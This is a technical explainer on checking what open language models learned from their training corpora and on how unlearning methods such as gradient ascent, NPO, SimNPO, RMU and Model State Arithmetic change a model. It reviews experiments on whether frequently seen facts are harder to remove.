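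The verifier can correct for false matches by reading a random sample of the matches. If 30 out of 100 state the fact, the verifier can multiply the co-occurrence count by 0.3. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 40%. This correction cannot recover statements that the search missed.

A search can miss paraphrases, which Ye and colleagues list as a limitation of their own exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem in program code. After the variables in a snippet were renamed, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another search method at finding the original source of snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name split a long match into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

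A co-occurrence search finds many rewordings of a fact because the two names usually stay the same. It can also find some translations, such as when a name like "Bergen" is spelled the same in English and Norwegian. But "Germany" becomes "Deutschland" in German, so a verifier needs the names in each language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether OLMo recalls it, across languages and from early in training. However, a Norwegian statement may do little for a model's answer in English, so it makes sense to also count each language separately.

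Near-duplicates are copies with small changes, such as a different headline or a corrected typo. Each one is a further exposure, but a search for the full original passage misses them. To find benchmark questions in web data despite such changes, Xu and colleagues cut each text into overlapping 50-character pieces and calculate the share that occur anywhere in the corpus. They call a text "dirty" if the share is at least 80% and "clean" if it is below 20%. A high share does not prove that the corpus contains a full copy, because the pieces may come from different documents, as happens with songs and books quoted in fragments across many pages. The verifier still has to retrieve the documents and compare them.

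Post-training datasets are easy to overlook because they are small. Krishnan and colleagues used an OLMo model that had been fine-tuned on Tulu, a collection of instructions and answers, but they counted only Dolma because its counts are much larger. That is reasonable for Paris and France, but less safe for the books in their low-frequency bucket, some of which co-occur with their authors only about 100 times. A single fine-tuning question about who wrote such a book could matter more than several passing mentions, because it comes late in training and has the same format as the test.

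A count may also come from the wrong corpus. The online service has a full index of Dolma version 1.7 but only a sample of version 1.6, after infini-gram's maintainers announced that they would retire the full 1.6 index. Someone testing a model trained on the older version might use the newer index and find a page that the model never saw. Similarly, the Hubble models were trained on at most 500 billion tokens of DCLM, while the online index of DCLM covers 4.3 trillion. If the training data were a random sample of the indexed text, a count from that index would be almost nine times too high. The index also contains none of the texts that Wei and colleagues planted.

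### From seen to learned

Even a correct exposure count shows only what the model had the opportunity to learn. Ye and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about names in the OLMo 2 corpus, each with four options. Accuracy is the share of correct answers across 11 attempts per question:

| Questions | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| About frequent names | 87% | 92% |
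| About names that occur once | 54% | 68% |
| About news events after the model's release | 33–34% | 44% |

Random guessing would give 25%, so the models seem to have learned something even from names that occurred once. But they also beat 25% on events they could not have seen, even though Ye and colleagues had first asked those questions without options and discarded any that at least one of three models ever answered correctly. The models were probably picking out plausible options, the weakness that Miao and colleagues describe. If the smaller model could guess 34% of the questions about once-seen names this way, it knew only about 30% of the answers, not 54%.

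A verifier should therefore ask the original model open-ended questions in several wordings. The number of correct answers needed to count a fact as learned also matters. *LMEnt* requires only one. With five questions and a 20% chance of guessing each one, a model that hasn't learned the fact would pass 67% of the time, if the guesses are independent. Requiring at least three correct answers reduces this to 6%.

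The verifier should also record the model's accuracy before unlearning. Krishnan and colleagues plot their OLMo models' accuracy on the forget set as a share of this starting value. On such a plot, a fall from 80% to 40% looks the same as a fall from 10% to 5%, although in the second case the model got few of the facts right to begin with.

When a fact's answer is guessable, the verifier can compare the answer's probability for the real name with its probability for invented names. To test for the fact that Aldersund grew up in Bergen, the verifier invents several Norwegian names, checks that none occurs in the corpus, inserts each into "[name] grew up in", and records the probability of "Bergen". If that probability averages 0.25 for the invented names and is 0.27 for Aldersund, the model is probably predicting "Bergen" just from the sound of the name. If it is 0.90 for Aldersund, the model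 has very likely learned something about him. The verifier needs several invented names because a single one might happen to resemble the name of a real person from Bergen.

To find knowledge that a model does not state, Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For names that occur once, the classifier gave the right answers an average score of 84% on the smaller model, while the model itself was 54% accurate. They conclude that the model often holds facts it fails to express. The gap between these figures exaggerates this, since an uninformed classifier would score 50%, while random guessing would give the model only 25% accuracy. But the classifier scored only 61–64% on unseen events, which supports their conclusion.

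None of these checks shows which document taught the model the fact. With a fully open model, a verifier can repeat them on the checkpoints saved just before and after the model trained on a particular document. If "Bergen" becomes much more probable after Aldersund's name but not after the invented names, that document is the likely source, provided the model saw no other statement of the fact between the two checkpoints. The verifier still needs to test the finished model, because later training may have erased the fact.

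## How the tested unlearning methods change a model

Once a verifier has shown that a model learned a fact from its corpus, the next question is what an unlearning method does to that fact. Most of the methods in the experiments on open models train the model further to reduce the sum of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + λ · retain loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The method averages the forget loss over the forget set and the retain loss over the retain set. The operator chooses λ, which sets how much the retain set counts.

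The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given question x. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so reducing the loss keeps the right answers to the retain questions probable. Nothing in the formula protects other knowledge if λ is zero, while a very large λ leaves the forget loss with little influence.

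Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied this weight in *Negative Preference Optimization* while removing 20 of the invented authors in TOFU. Raising it from 0 to 2 improved the model's utility and its forget quality, which measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one. Between 2 and 5, utility kept rising but forget quality fell. They suspect that the retain examples preserve the usual form of an answer while the forget loss changes its content. A retrained model would also give fluent but wrong answers.

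The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. A few approaches don't use one, such as deleting the weights that store a memorized passage or building a model with removable parts.

### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent uses the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

forget loss = log p(y|x)

Reducing this loss makes the answer less probable. Gradient ascent has no retain loss, and gradient difference is the same method with one added.

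The loss, log p(y|x), has no lower bound. It is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

Suppose "Bergen" is a single token, and the model initially gives it a probability of 0.9 when asked where Henrik Aldersund grew up. The model computes a score for every possible next token and then converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient, which sets the direction and relative size of each training step, depends on how fast the loss changes with these scores. For the score of "Bergen", the size of this rate is 1 − p, where p is the probability of "Bergen". It is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p has fallen to 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes the score down about ten times as hard at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.9.

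The weights that produce that score also help the model produce other city names, other biographies and ordinary English, and each unnecessary step disturbs them. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which utility drops to zero and the model produces gibberish. They prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. When they used gradient ascent to remove two TOFU authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. It is hard for an operator to stop at the peak because its position varies from case to case and computing forget quality requires a retrained model for comparison.

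Adding a retain loss limits the damage to the model's utility, but the forget loss still has no minimum. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove ten TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. Gradient ascent reduced utility from 0.62 to zero, while gradient difference, which adds a retain loss, left it at 0.56. Both methods scored below 0.00000001 on forget quality, far under the 0.05 threshold.

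### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats each forget example as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. Its forget loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the answer's current probability, p₀ is its probability in the original model, and β is a positive number that the operator chooses. This loss has a floor: it approaches zero as p does. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

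W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

At the start, p equals p₀, so W is 1 and the two methods take the same first step. W then shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. The table shows how strongly each method pushes down the score of "Bergen", calculated as W · (1 − p), with W fixed at 1 for gradient ascent.

| Probability of "Bergen" | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (before unlearning) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
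| 0.01 (later) | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

With β at 1, NPO's push has nearly stopped by the time the probability reaches 0.01. With β at 0.1, W is still 0.78 at that point, and the push is almost eight times as strong as at the start. A small β restrains the method more when answers are long, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the probability of each token in a 20-token answer falls to a third of its original value, W is 0.2 even with β at 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

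Common optimizers rescale the gradient, so the training steps do not shrink in exact proportion to these numbers. W still determines how much a forgotten example affects training relative to the other forget examples and the retain set.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where gradient ascent moves a model away from its original weights at a steady rate, the distance NPO moves it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method they tried that removed 20 authors with a forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility.

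NPO diverges more slowly than gradient ascent, but it can still collapse. Fan and colleagues point out that W stays close to 1 early in training, so NPO can do much of gradient ascent's damage before the restraint takes effect. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran both methods for longer on the MUSE benchmark, and both models collapsed, though NPO took more steps. The NPO model at first barely changed on the forget set, then unlearned briefly, then broke down. NPO's results therefore depend heavily on when the researchers stopped training.

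### SimNPO

SimNPO, which Fan and colleagues propose, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the answer's length. In its usual form, the forget loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + p^(β/n)),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The multiplier on the gradient becomes

2p^(β/n) / (1 + p^(β/n)) · 1/n.

Suppose that before unlearning, a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. NPO compares the model with the original, so it starts with a multiplier of 1 for both, even though the second answer is already very unlikely. With β at 1, SimNPO starts with 0.95 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so it concentrates on the answer the model is likely to give. This should help when a forget set mixes well-learned facts with barely learned ones. The division by n gives long answers less weight, because Fan and colleagues found short ones harder to remove.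 NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the TOFU forget set and 0.81 on the longer half.

In a test of unlearning ten fictitious authors, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO. Utility fell only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.58 with SimNPO and 0.57 with NPO. But utility averages scores on real authors, world facts and the retained fictitious authors. Both methods did most of their damage to knowledge of the retained authors, which is the most similar to the forget set. ROUGE-L for those authors fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and to 0.47 with NPO.

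Several experiments on models with public training data also use SimNPO. Krishnan and colleagues applied it to OLMo alongside gradient ascent and refusal training. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) used it for its main comparison of ways to choose a forget set.

### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches the model a new answer to the forget questions:

forget loss = −log p("I don't know" | x)

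This is ordinary training on a short text. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model always gives that reply, so it doesn't keep changing the model indefinitely, as gradient ascent does. But the loss doesn't include the old answer. "Bergen" becomes less likely after the question only because "I don't know" becomes more likely, and the model can still link Aldersund to Bergen in other contexts. That would explain why the models that Krishnan and colleagues trained to refuse could still complete the biographies.

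The refusals also spread to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, ROUGE-L on questions about real authors fell from 0.93 to 0.65. A retrained model would probably guess at Aldersund's home town instead of refusing. If a model refuses questions about him but guesses about similar people, an outsider can infer that somebody asked for his removal.

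### UNDIAL

UNDIAL gives training a fixed target, which Dong and colleagues build from the original model's own predictions:

1. Run the original model on a forget text and record its scores for the next token at each position.
2. Subtract a number γ from the score of the token that actually comes next.
3. Convert the adjusted scores to probabilities.
4. Train the model to reproduce those probabilities.

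Suppose the original model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.90, "Oslo" 0.05, and all other tokens a combined 0.05. With γ at 3, the target probabilities are 0.31 for "Bergen" and 0.35 for "Oslo". With γ at 10, they are 0.0004 and 0.50. Tokens other than "Bergen" keep the same proportions to one another, which helps preserve the rest of the model's language. Once the model matches the target, the gradient is zero, so further training doesn't change the model.

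The target is still a guess at what a retrained model would predict. If that model would give "Bergen" a probability of 0.25 because Aldersund's name is Norwegian, a γ of 10 would make the answer suspiciously rare.

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on passages from the Pile that GPT-Neo, a small open model, had memorized. They measured how closely the model's writing resembled human text with a score called MAUVE, where higher is better. The original model scored 0.72. It scored 0.44 after UNDIAL with γ at 30, and 0.03 after NPO at the stronger of its two settings. But UNDIAL raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, from 17 to 65, which suggests less fluent writing.

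### Disturbing the internal representations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, changes the model's internal activations directly. Its losses compare h, the activations that the model computes for a token at a chosen layer, with two different targets:

forget loss = ‖h − c·u‖²

retain loss = ‖h − h₀‖²

Here u is a random direction that stays fixed during unlearning, c is a number that scales it, and h₀ is the original model's activation for the same token. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that the method pushes activations for forget texts towards the random target and keeps those for retain texts near their original values. When the model processes a forget text, its later layers then receive something close to noise and cannot use it to produce a sensible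 answer.

RMU changes only a narrow window of layers, according to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025). It needs only texts on the subject, not correct answers to suppress, so it suits broad topics such as hazardous biology. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU can lower scores on WMDP's biology questions without greatly lowering scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. But scrambling the activations for a subject does not show that the model has lost the information, because the layers before the window may still compute it.

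### Why a fact can outlast its answer

Most of these methods calculate the forget loss on individual token sequences, so training can reduce the loss by changing only how the model words its answer, without removing the fact the operator wants removed.

For instance, the forget set might pair the question about Aldersund with the answer "He grew up in Bergen". The probability of that sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one improbable token makes the whole sentence improbable. If the probability of starting with "He" falls from 0.95 to 0.001, the sentence becomes 950 times less probable. The model might still give "Bergen" a probability of 0.9 after "He grew up in".

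Gradient ascent tends to start with the wrong tokens. It pushes down each token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so it pushes a token with a probability of 0.5 fifty times as hard as one with a probability of 0.99. If the model is certain of "Bergen" but unsure how to begin the sentence, the first steps mostly change the beginning.

The model can also recall the fact in response to other prompts, such as "Who grew up in Bergen?" or an unfinished biography. Unlearning on the direct question changes those responses only as far as they depend on the same weights. Part of the effect may also be a general loss of ability to answer questions. When Krishnan and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model with 20 million parameters forget people's employers, its accuracy on questions about people outside the forget and retain sets fell by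 25%, but its accuracy at completing their biographies fell by only 10%.

In larger models too, unlearning can suppress the answer to a question without removing the fact behind it. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) applied gradient difference to OLMo-3-7B. Exact-match accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on other questions about the same scientific claims. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple rewording of the prompts raised unlearned models' scores on the material targeted for removal tenfold.

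### Subtracting a text's effect with an earlier checkpoint

Instead of choosing an answer to suppress, Model State Arithmetic estimates how the forget set changed the weights and subtracts that change. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Revisiting the Past*. The operator proceeds as follows:

1. Take a checkpoint from before the model encountered the forget set, with weights w₀.
2. Fine-tune it on the forget set, which gives weights w₁.
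3. Calculate the forget vector, w₁ − w₀.
4. Subtract a multiple α of that vector from the weights of the final model.

If one weight rises from 0.20 to 0.26 during the fine-tuning and is 0.50 in the final model, an α of 1 lowers it to 0.44. The operator can also fine-tune on a sample of the retain set and add a multiple of the resulting change. Using the early checkpoint itself would remove the forget set completely but also discard everything the model learned afterwards.

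An older technique, the task vector, calculates the change by fine-tuning the final model instead. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this gives a poorer estimate because the final model already contains the material.

The paper tests its method on OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. It names Pythia as another family with suitable checkpoints but reports no results for it. In one experiment, OLMo-2-7B was fine-tuned on TOFU and then made to unlearn 20 of the dataset's authors. GPT-4o judged whether each of the model's answers was closest to the true answer, to a false one, or to the answer of a model that never saw those authors.

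| Model or method | Forgotten authors: not closest to the truth | Forgotten authors: closest to the never-exposed model | Retained authors: correct or like the never-exposed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Model State Arithmetic, latest checkpoint | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |
| Gradient difference | 45% | 23% | 83% |
| UNDIAL | 48% | 23% | 86% |

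RMU was best at preventing true answers and preserving knowledge of the retained authors, but its answers rarely resembled those of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, partly because it often refused. RMU might suit somebody who only wants the information withheld, but Model State Arithmetic would be better for undoing the data's influence. UNDIAL trained stably, but the model still gave the true answer about half the time.

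A second experiment tested whether unlearning could restore lost knowledge. Rezaei and colleagues trained OLMo on documents with false claims about well-known people and things, which cut its accuracy on questions about those subjects from 49.8% to 37.6%. Model State Arithmetic raised accuracy to 47.8%. The next best method reached 40.3%, and gradient difference reduced accuracy further, to 21.3%.

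The method needs a checkpoint from before the exposure. Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. The method scored 0.70 on forget quality with a checkpoint from before the TOFU training, and close to zero with one from between the two stages. But a very early checkpoint is less useful. When they used an OLMo checkpoint from 500 billion tokens into a pretraining run of about 4 trillion, performance on the retained TOFU authors fell to 64%.

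In all these experiments, Rezaei and colleagues introduced the forget set through additional training, so the results do not show that the method can remove a page from OLMo's original corpus. To try that with Aldersund's page, an operator would need to know when the page entered training and use the last checkpoint before that point. A fact that occurs thousands of times in the corpus would probably have appeared before any checkpoint capable enough to be useful.

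## How often a fact was seen and how well it can be removed

A training corpus may state one fact a few times and another a million times, yet the usual unlearning methods treat every item in a forget set alike. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether facts that a model met more often are harder to remove. In one study, they trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, so they could control how often each fact appeared. In the other, they used OLMo-7B and real facts, and estimated the counts from Dolma, the model's training corpus.

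### Ten thousand invented biographies

For the controlled study, they made up 10,000 people by drawing names, birthdays, birth cities, universities, degree subjects and employers at random from lists. A program turned each person's details into a six-sentence biography, with 50 possible templates for each sentence. It also wrote six questions and answers per person, such as which company the person worked for. They then divided the people into four groups:

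| Group | Share of people | Biographies in training | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| High-count | 16.7% | Yes, ten times as often | No |
| Low-count | 16.7% | Yes | No |
| Utility | 16.6% | Yes | No |

The high-count group supplied about two thirds of all the biographies in training. For each of the group's extra biographies, the program chose new templates and kept only the details the same, so the extras were not exact copies.

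Krishnan and colleagues trained four models with the GPT-2 architecture (20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters) for 100 passes over this material. The models learned how to answer questions from those about the retain group. The other questions tested whether they could do the same for people they had seen only in biographies. By the end of training, the models completed biographies with close to 99% accuracy (measured by ROUGE-L) and answered the held-out questions with about 80% accuracy. Accuracy reached that level sooner on the high-count questions, but the other groups had nearly caught up by the end.

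Each unlearning run then targeted one kind of detail, such as the employer, for either the high-count or the low-count group. The forget and retain sets contained only questions. Krishnan and colleagues gave the retain loss a weight of 20 or 25 and kept training the model on the wording of the forget questions, since only the answers needed to be removed. They found that this made the process more stable.

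In the runs that used gradient ascent to remove employers from the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on the forget questions fell well below 20% for both high-count and low-count biographies. But when the model was given a biography up to the employer's name, it completed the high-count biographies with about 20 points more accuracy than the low-count ones. A verifier who only asked questions would have concluded that the model had forgotten both groups equally well.

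The question scores probably fell similarly in both groups because gradient ascent acted directly on those answers and neither group had an advantage on them. The model had never trained on either group's questions, and it started with nearly the same accuracy on both. Unlearning did not use the biographies, so completion scores could fall only through changes to weights that the two tasks share.

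Krishnan and colleagues attribute the difference in completion to the extra biographies but don't test how it arises. Repetition may have given the right employer a larger lead over other companies. Suppose the right employer's score is 8 points above the next company's for a high-count person and 4 points above it for a low-count person. If unlearning cuts both leads by 5 points, the model still completes the high-count person's biography correctly but gets the low-count person's wrong.

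### Larger models and refusals

Models of every size retained more of the high-count group's biographies after unlearning, and SimNPO produced the same pattern as gradient ascent. These results are averages over four kinds of detail and three runs with different random seeds, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain them.

Krishnan and colleagues also report that larger models kept more of the biographies while losing the ability to answer the questions. They conclude that complete removal becomes harder as models grow. But they used a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain weight of 20 for the two smaller models, and 0.00008 and 25 for the two larger ones. The lower learning rate and higher retain weight could themselves preserve more of the biographies. The comparison between high-count and low-count people avoids this problem because it is made within a single model.

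Refusal training barely affected the models' ability to complete biographies, and how often a fact had been seen made no difference. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorized "I don't know" as a reply, since the phrase had never appeared in their training data. This result doesn't count against the frequency hypothesis, because a method that removes so little cannot show which biographies are harder to remove.

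### Capitals, authors and Wikipedia questions in OLMo

Krishnan and colleagues assembled three sets of real questions for OLMo-7B. The first set covers the capitals of countries and territories, and its questions are always worded the same way. The second covers who wrote various books, with the question worded in several ways. The third comes from ZSRE, an existing benchmark of Wikipedia questions about many kinds of relation, such as who Jesus's mother was and which operating system uses Kqueue.

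They sorted each set by how often the two names occur within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, and split it into three equal buckets. They then unlearned either the low-count or the high-count bucket, using the middle one as the retain set. From each bucket they unlearned, they took the 100 most frequent facts. The capitals buckets probably hold fewer than 100 facts, since there are too few countries and territories to fill three buckets of that size.

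| Dataset | Low-count median (range) | Middle median | High-count median (range) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 (1–44,341) | 202,202 | 1,749,344 (640,168–27,999,928) | 357 |
| ZSRE | 226 (210–239) | 1,940 | 185,913 (79,823–9,009,989) | 823 |
| Books | 124 (101–152) | 7,436 | 21,362 (13,255–209,420) | 172 |

"Low" and "high" counts are relative to each dataset. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, occur together 44,341 times and are in the low-count group for capitals, while the novel *Outlander* and its author, Diana Gabaldon, occur together 24,536 times and are in the high-count group for books. The study's results therefore cannot be used to set a threshold above which a fact becomes hard to remove.

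Krishnan and colleagues asked the unlearned models reworded questions and scored the generated answers. They also showed the models each question with its answer and measured the probabilities they assigned to the verdicts "True" and "False". The table lists the tests on which they report that the model lost low-count facts faster or more thoroughly.

| Method | Capitals | ZSRE | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
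| Gradient ascent | Both | Both | Generated answers |
| SimNPO | Both | Both | None specified |
| Refusal training | Both | Both | True/false |

They write that, for an equal loss of utility, accuracy on the reworded questions either fell less for high-count facts or fell while the true/false score stayed at 99% or higher. Comparing methods at equal utility is fairer than comparing them after equal numbers of steps, because a method can remove any fact by ruining the model. The effect also appears with SimNPO on capitals and ZSRE, although Dorna and colleagues ranked SimNPO first among eight methods.

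The evidence from books is weaker. The paper's main text reports that scores on low-count facts fell further on both tests in every experiment, but the paper makes weaker claims when it describes the individual book results. It plots the results as curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the effect is hard to state for any dataset. Books have the smallest ratio between the buckets, which might explain the weaker result. Counting errors like the one that put *Othello* in the low-count bucket might also contribute.

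### Producing an answer and recognizing it

The true/false prompt starts with ten solved examples. One gives "Leonardo da Vinci" as the painter of the Mona Lisa and is marked "True", and another gives "France" as the place where pizza was invented and is marked "False". The prompt then adds a fact from the forget set, such as one about China and Beijing, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False".

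A model can do well on this test after failing the open question because the two tests require different outputs. Unlearning makes "Beijing" improbable after a question about China's capital. The true/false prompt already contains "Beijing", so the model only has to produce "True", which unlearning never penalized. If the model still associates the city with the country, it can recognize an answer it no longer gives. Results for the biographies similarly differed between answering a question and completing a sentence.

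However, the test as Krishnan and colleagues describe it presents every forget-set fact with its correct answer, so a model that always favoured "True" would get a perfect score without knowing any of the facts. A verifier could check for this by adding wrong answers. If "True" has a probability of 0.99 after "Beijing" and 0.20 after "Shanghai", the model still distinguishes the capital from another large Chinese city. If the probability after "Shanghai" is 0.98, the high score for "Beijing" is not evidence that the model knows the capital.

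A general bias towards "True" would not explain why the score fell for low-count facts and stayed high for high-count ones. But the model's confidence in the low-count facts might have been lower from the start, in which case a smaller disturbance would have been enough to shift its answers towards "False". One of the ten examples is also mislabelled, because it marks "No" as a "False" answer to whether sharks are mammals. The same examples precede every fact, so this error probably adds noise without favouring either bucket.

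Utility scores disagreed in the same way. Krishnan and colleagues tested open question answering with FLAN, a collection of language tasks in OLMo's instruction-tuning data, and with TOFU's questions about world facts. These scores fell in every experiment, and most when the prompt contained no solved examples, which suggests that part of the loss was in the ability to answer questions without examples.

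Scores on shortened versions of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text), did not fall, even in runs where the model got much worse at answering open questions. While choosing settings, Krishnan and colleagues found that the probability-based scores did not track open question answering, so they used FLAN and the world facts to check for damage. They also found that models collapsed more often than they forgot effectively.

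The choice of tests can therefore determine whether unlearning appears to have worked. Suppose a developer tests the forget set with generated answers and utility with multiple choice. The facts seem to be gone and the model seems undamaged. A critic who swaps the tests could report that the same model still has the facts and has become worse at answering questions. Using both kinds of test on both the forget set and the utility material reveals the disagreement.

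### Whether frequency is the cause

In the OLMo experiments, facts with high counts were harder to remove, but the counts were not randomly assigned. Facts about the capitals of France and Aruba, for example, differ in many ways besides their frequency in Dolma, and some of those differences could also make one fact harder to remove than the other.

OLMo probably knew the high-count facts better before unlearning. Gradient ascent has only a weak effect on answers the model is almost certain of, so accuracy on high-count facts might just take longer to start falling. Plotting accuracy relative to its starting value, as Krishnan and colleagues do, doesn't remove this difference in certainty.

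The controlled study addresses part of this objection. Both groups started with similar accuracy on questions and on biographies, and a difference in completion still appeared. The model may still have been more certain of the high-count biographies, since a completion can be correct whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99. If so, repetition would make a fact harder to remove by making the model more certain of it, and frequency would still be the underlying cause.

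Frequent facts also tend to have more connections to other facts. A page that mentions Paris as the capital may also mention the president, the parliament and the Eiffel Tower. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that facts are harder to remove selectively when the model learned them in the same paragraph as facts it should keep. They fine-tuned models on paragraphs about invented people, then tried to remove some of the facts in a paragraph and keep the rest. They scored each attempt on a scale where 0.5 means the model loses the facts targeted for removal and the retained facts at the same rate, and higher scores mean more selective removal. The scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.61. When they instead removed everything about 12 people, so that the forget set matched whole paragraphs, the score rose in all 18 comparisons.

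A fact's connections to other knowledge do not always make it harder to remove. Shah (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored how entangled each fact was with the rest of a model's knowledge and compared the scores with what leaked after unlearning. More entangled facts leaked more under a method called WHP (correlations of 0.16 to 0.33) but less under gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions (−0.14 to −0.25). Even the strongest correlation explains only about 11% of the variation. If frequency mattered only because frequent facts are more entangled, Shah's results suggest that gradient ascent would remove them more easily. Krishnan and colleagues found the opposite, although they used a different retain loss.

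In the controlled study, every biography contains the same six kinds of detail, so an employer appears with the same number of other details in the high-count and low-count groups. The people are invented and have no fame outside the training data. Neither connections to other details nor fame can easily explain the difference in completion between the groups.

The retain set in the OLMo study could have favoured high-count facts. Training on its middle-bucket facts may protect other facts with similar counts, and in both datasets the high-count bucket is closer to the middle than the low-count bucket is. For books, the high-count median is three times the middle median, which is 60 times the low-count median. For capitals, the corresponding ratios are 9 and 41.

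In ZSRE, the middle median is only 9 times the low-count median, while the high-count median is 96 times the middle one, so the same kind of protection would have helped the low-count facts. The model still lost those facts more readily. The effect was also weakest for books, where the retain set should have favoured high-count facts most. An unbalanced retain set therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though it could have changed the size of the effect. In the controlled study, people in the retain group had as many biographies as people in the low-count group, so protection based on frequency would have helped the low-count group and worked against the observed result.

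The Tulu instruction-tuning data, which Krishnan and colleagues left out of their counts, could also have strengthened the high-count facts, because it is more likely to include a question about the capital of France than one about the capital of Aruba. The small models had no separate instruction-tuning stage, and their training data contained no questions about the people whose details were to be removed.

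One way to test this objection is to repeat the unlearning on OLMo's base model, before instruction tuning. Ai2 reports that the team has published its evaluation datasets for OLMo, so the same facts can be used again. It would also help to draw the retain set equally from all three buckets.

### Repetition or variety

The controlled study does not show whether repetition or variety made the biographies harder to remove, because each high-count person had biographies in about ten different wordings and each low-count person had only one. The completion test used newly chosen templates, so it may have favoured people whom the models knew from several wordings. Before unlearning, the models completed such biographies almost perfectly for all groups, but variety might still have made the knowledge more resistant to damage.

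Wu and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on one description of each invented fact with models fine-tuned on three paraphrases. They applied gradient ascent and task vectors to both and measured how selectively each method removed the target facts. Removal was at least as selective in the models trained on paraphrases in 44 of 48 comparisons when tested on unseen wordings, and in 39 of 48 when tested on the original training texts. This suggests that varied wording does not make removal harder.

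But Wu and colleagues also paraphrased the retained facts. Their models may have done better because the retained facts resisted damage, even if the target facts were no easier to remove. Krishnan and colleagues varied the wording only for the high-count group. A cleaner test would repeat a single text a randomly chosen number of times, as Hubble did with much of its planted material.

The controlled study also covers a narrow range. Its models were trained for 100 passes over the data, so it compares low-count biographies seen at least 100 times with others seen at least 1,000 times. It doesn't cover a page like Henrik Aldersund's, which a large model might be trained on only once. The OLMo data for ZSRE and books don't include such rare facts either, since the lowest counts in the experiment were 210 and 101, respectively. Some capitals had lower counts, but half of the low-count capitals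 had counts of 4,897 or more.

### Popular and rare entities

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) later used popularity instead of counts in *The Silence of the Facts*, a student workshop paper from the computational linguistics conference ACL. They ranked the facts in 11,600 questions from PopQA, a collection based on Wikidata, by the average monthly views of the Wikipedia page about each question's subject. They then unlearned the most or the least popular 5, 10 or 15% of the facts.

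Page views measure how many people read about a subject, not how many texts in a corpus state a given fact. Every question about France receives the same popularity score, whether it is about the capital or a fact that few texts mention. A person in the news may also attract many readers long after a model's training data were collected. Neither Meta nor Google publishes the training data for the models in the study, so outsiders cannot compare the page views with the true counts.

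The popularity measure predicts what a model knows. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B had a ROUGE-L score of 0.54 on the most popular 15% of facts and 0.05 on the least popular 15%. The study can therefore show whether unlearning works differently on facts about well-known subjects, but not that the number of exposures causes the difference.

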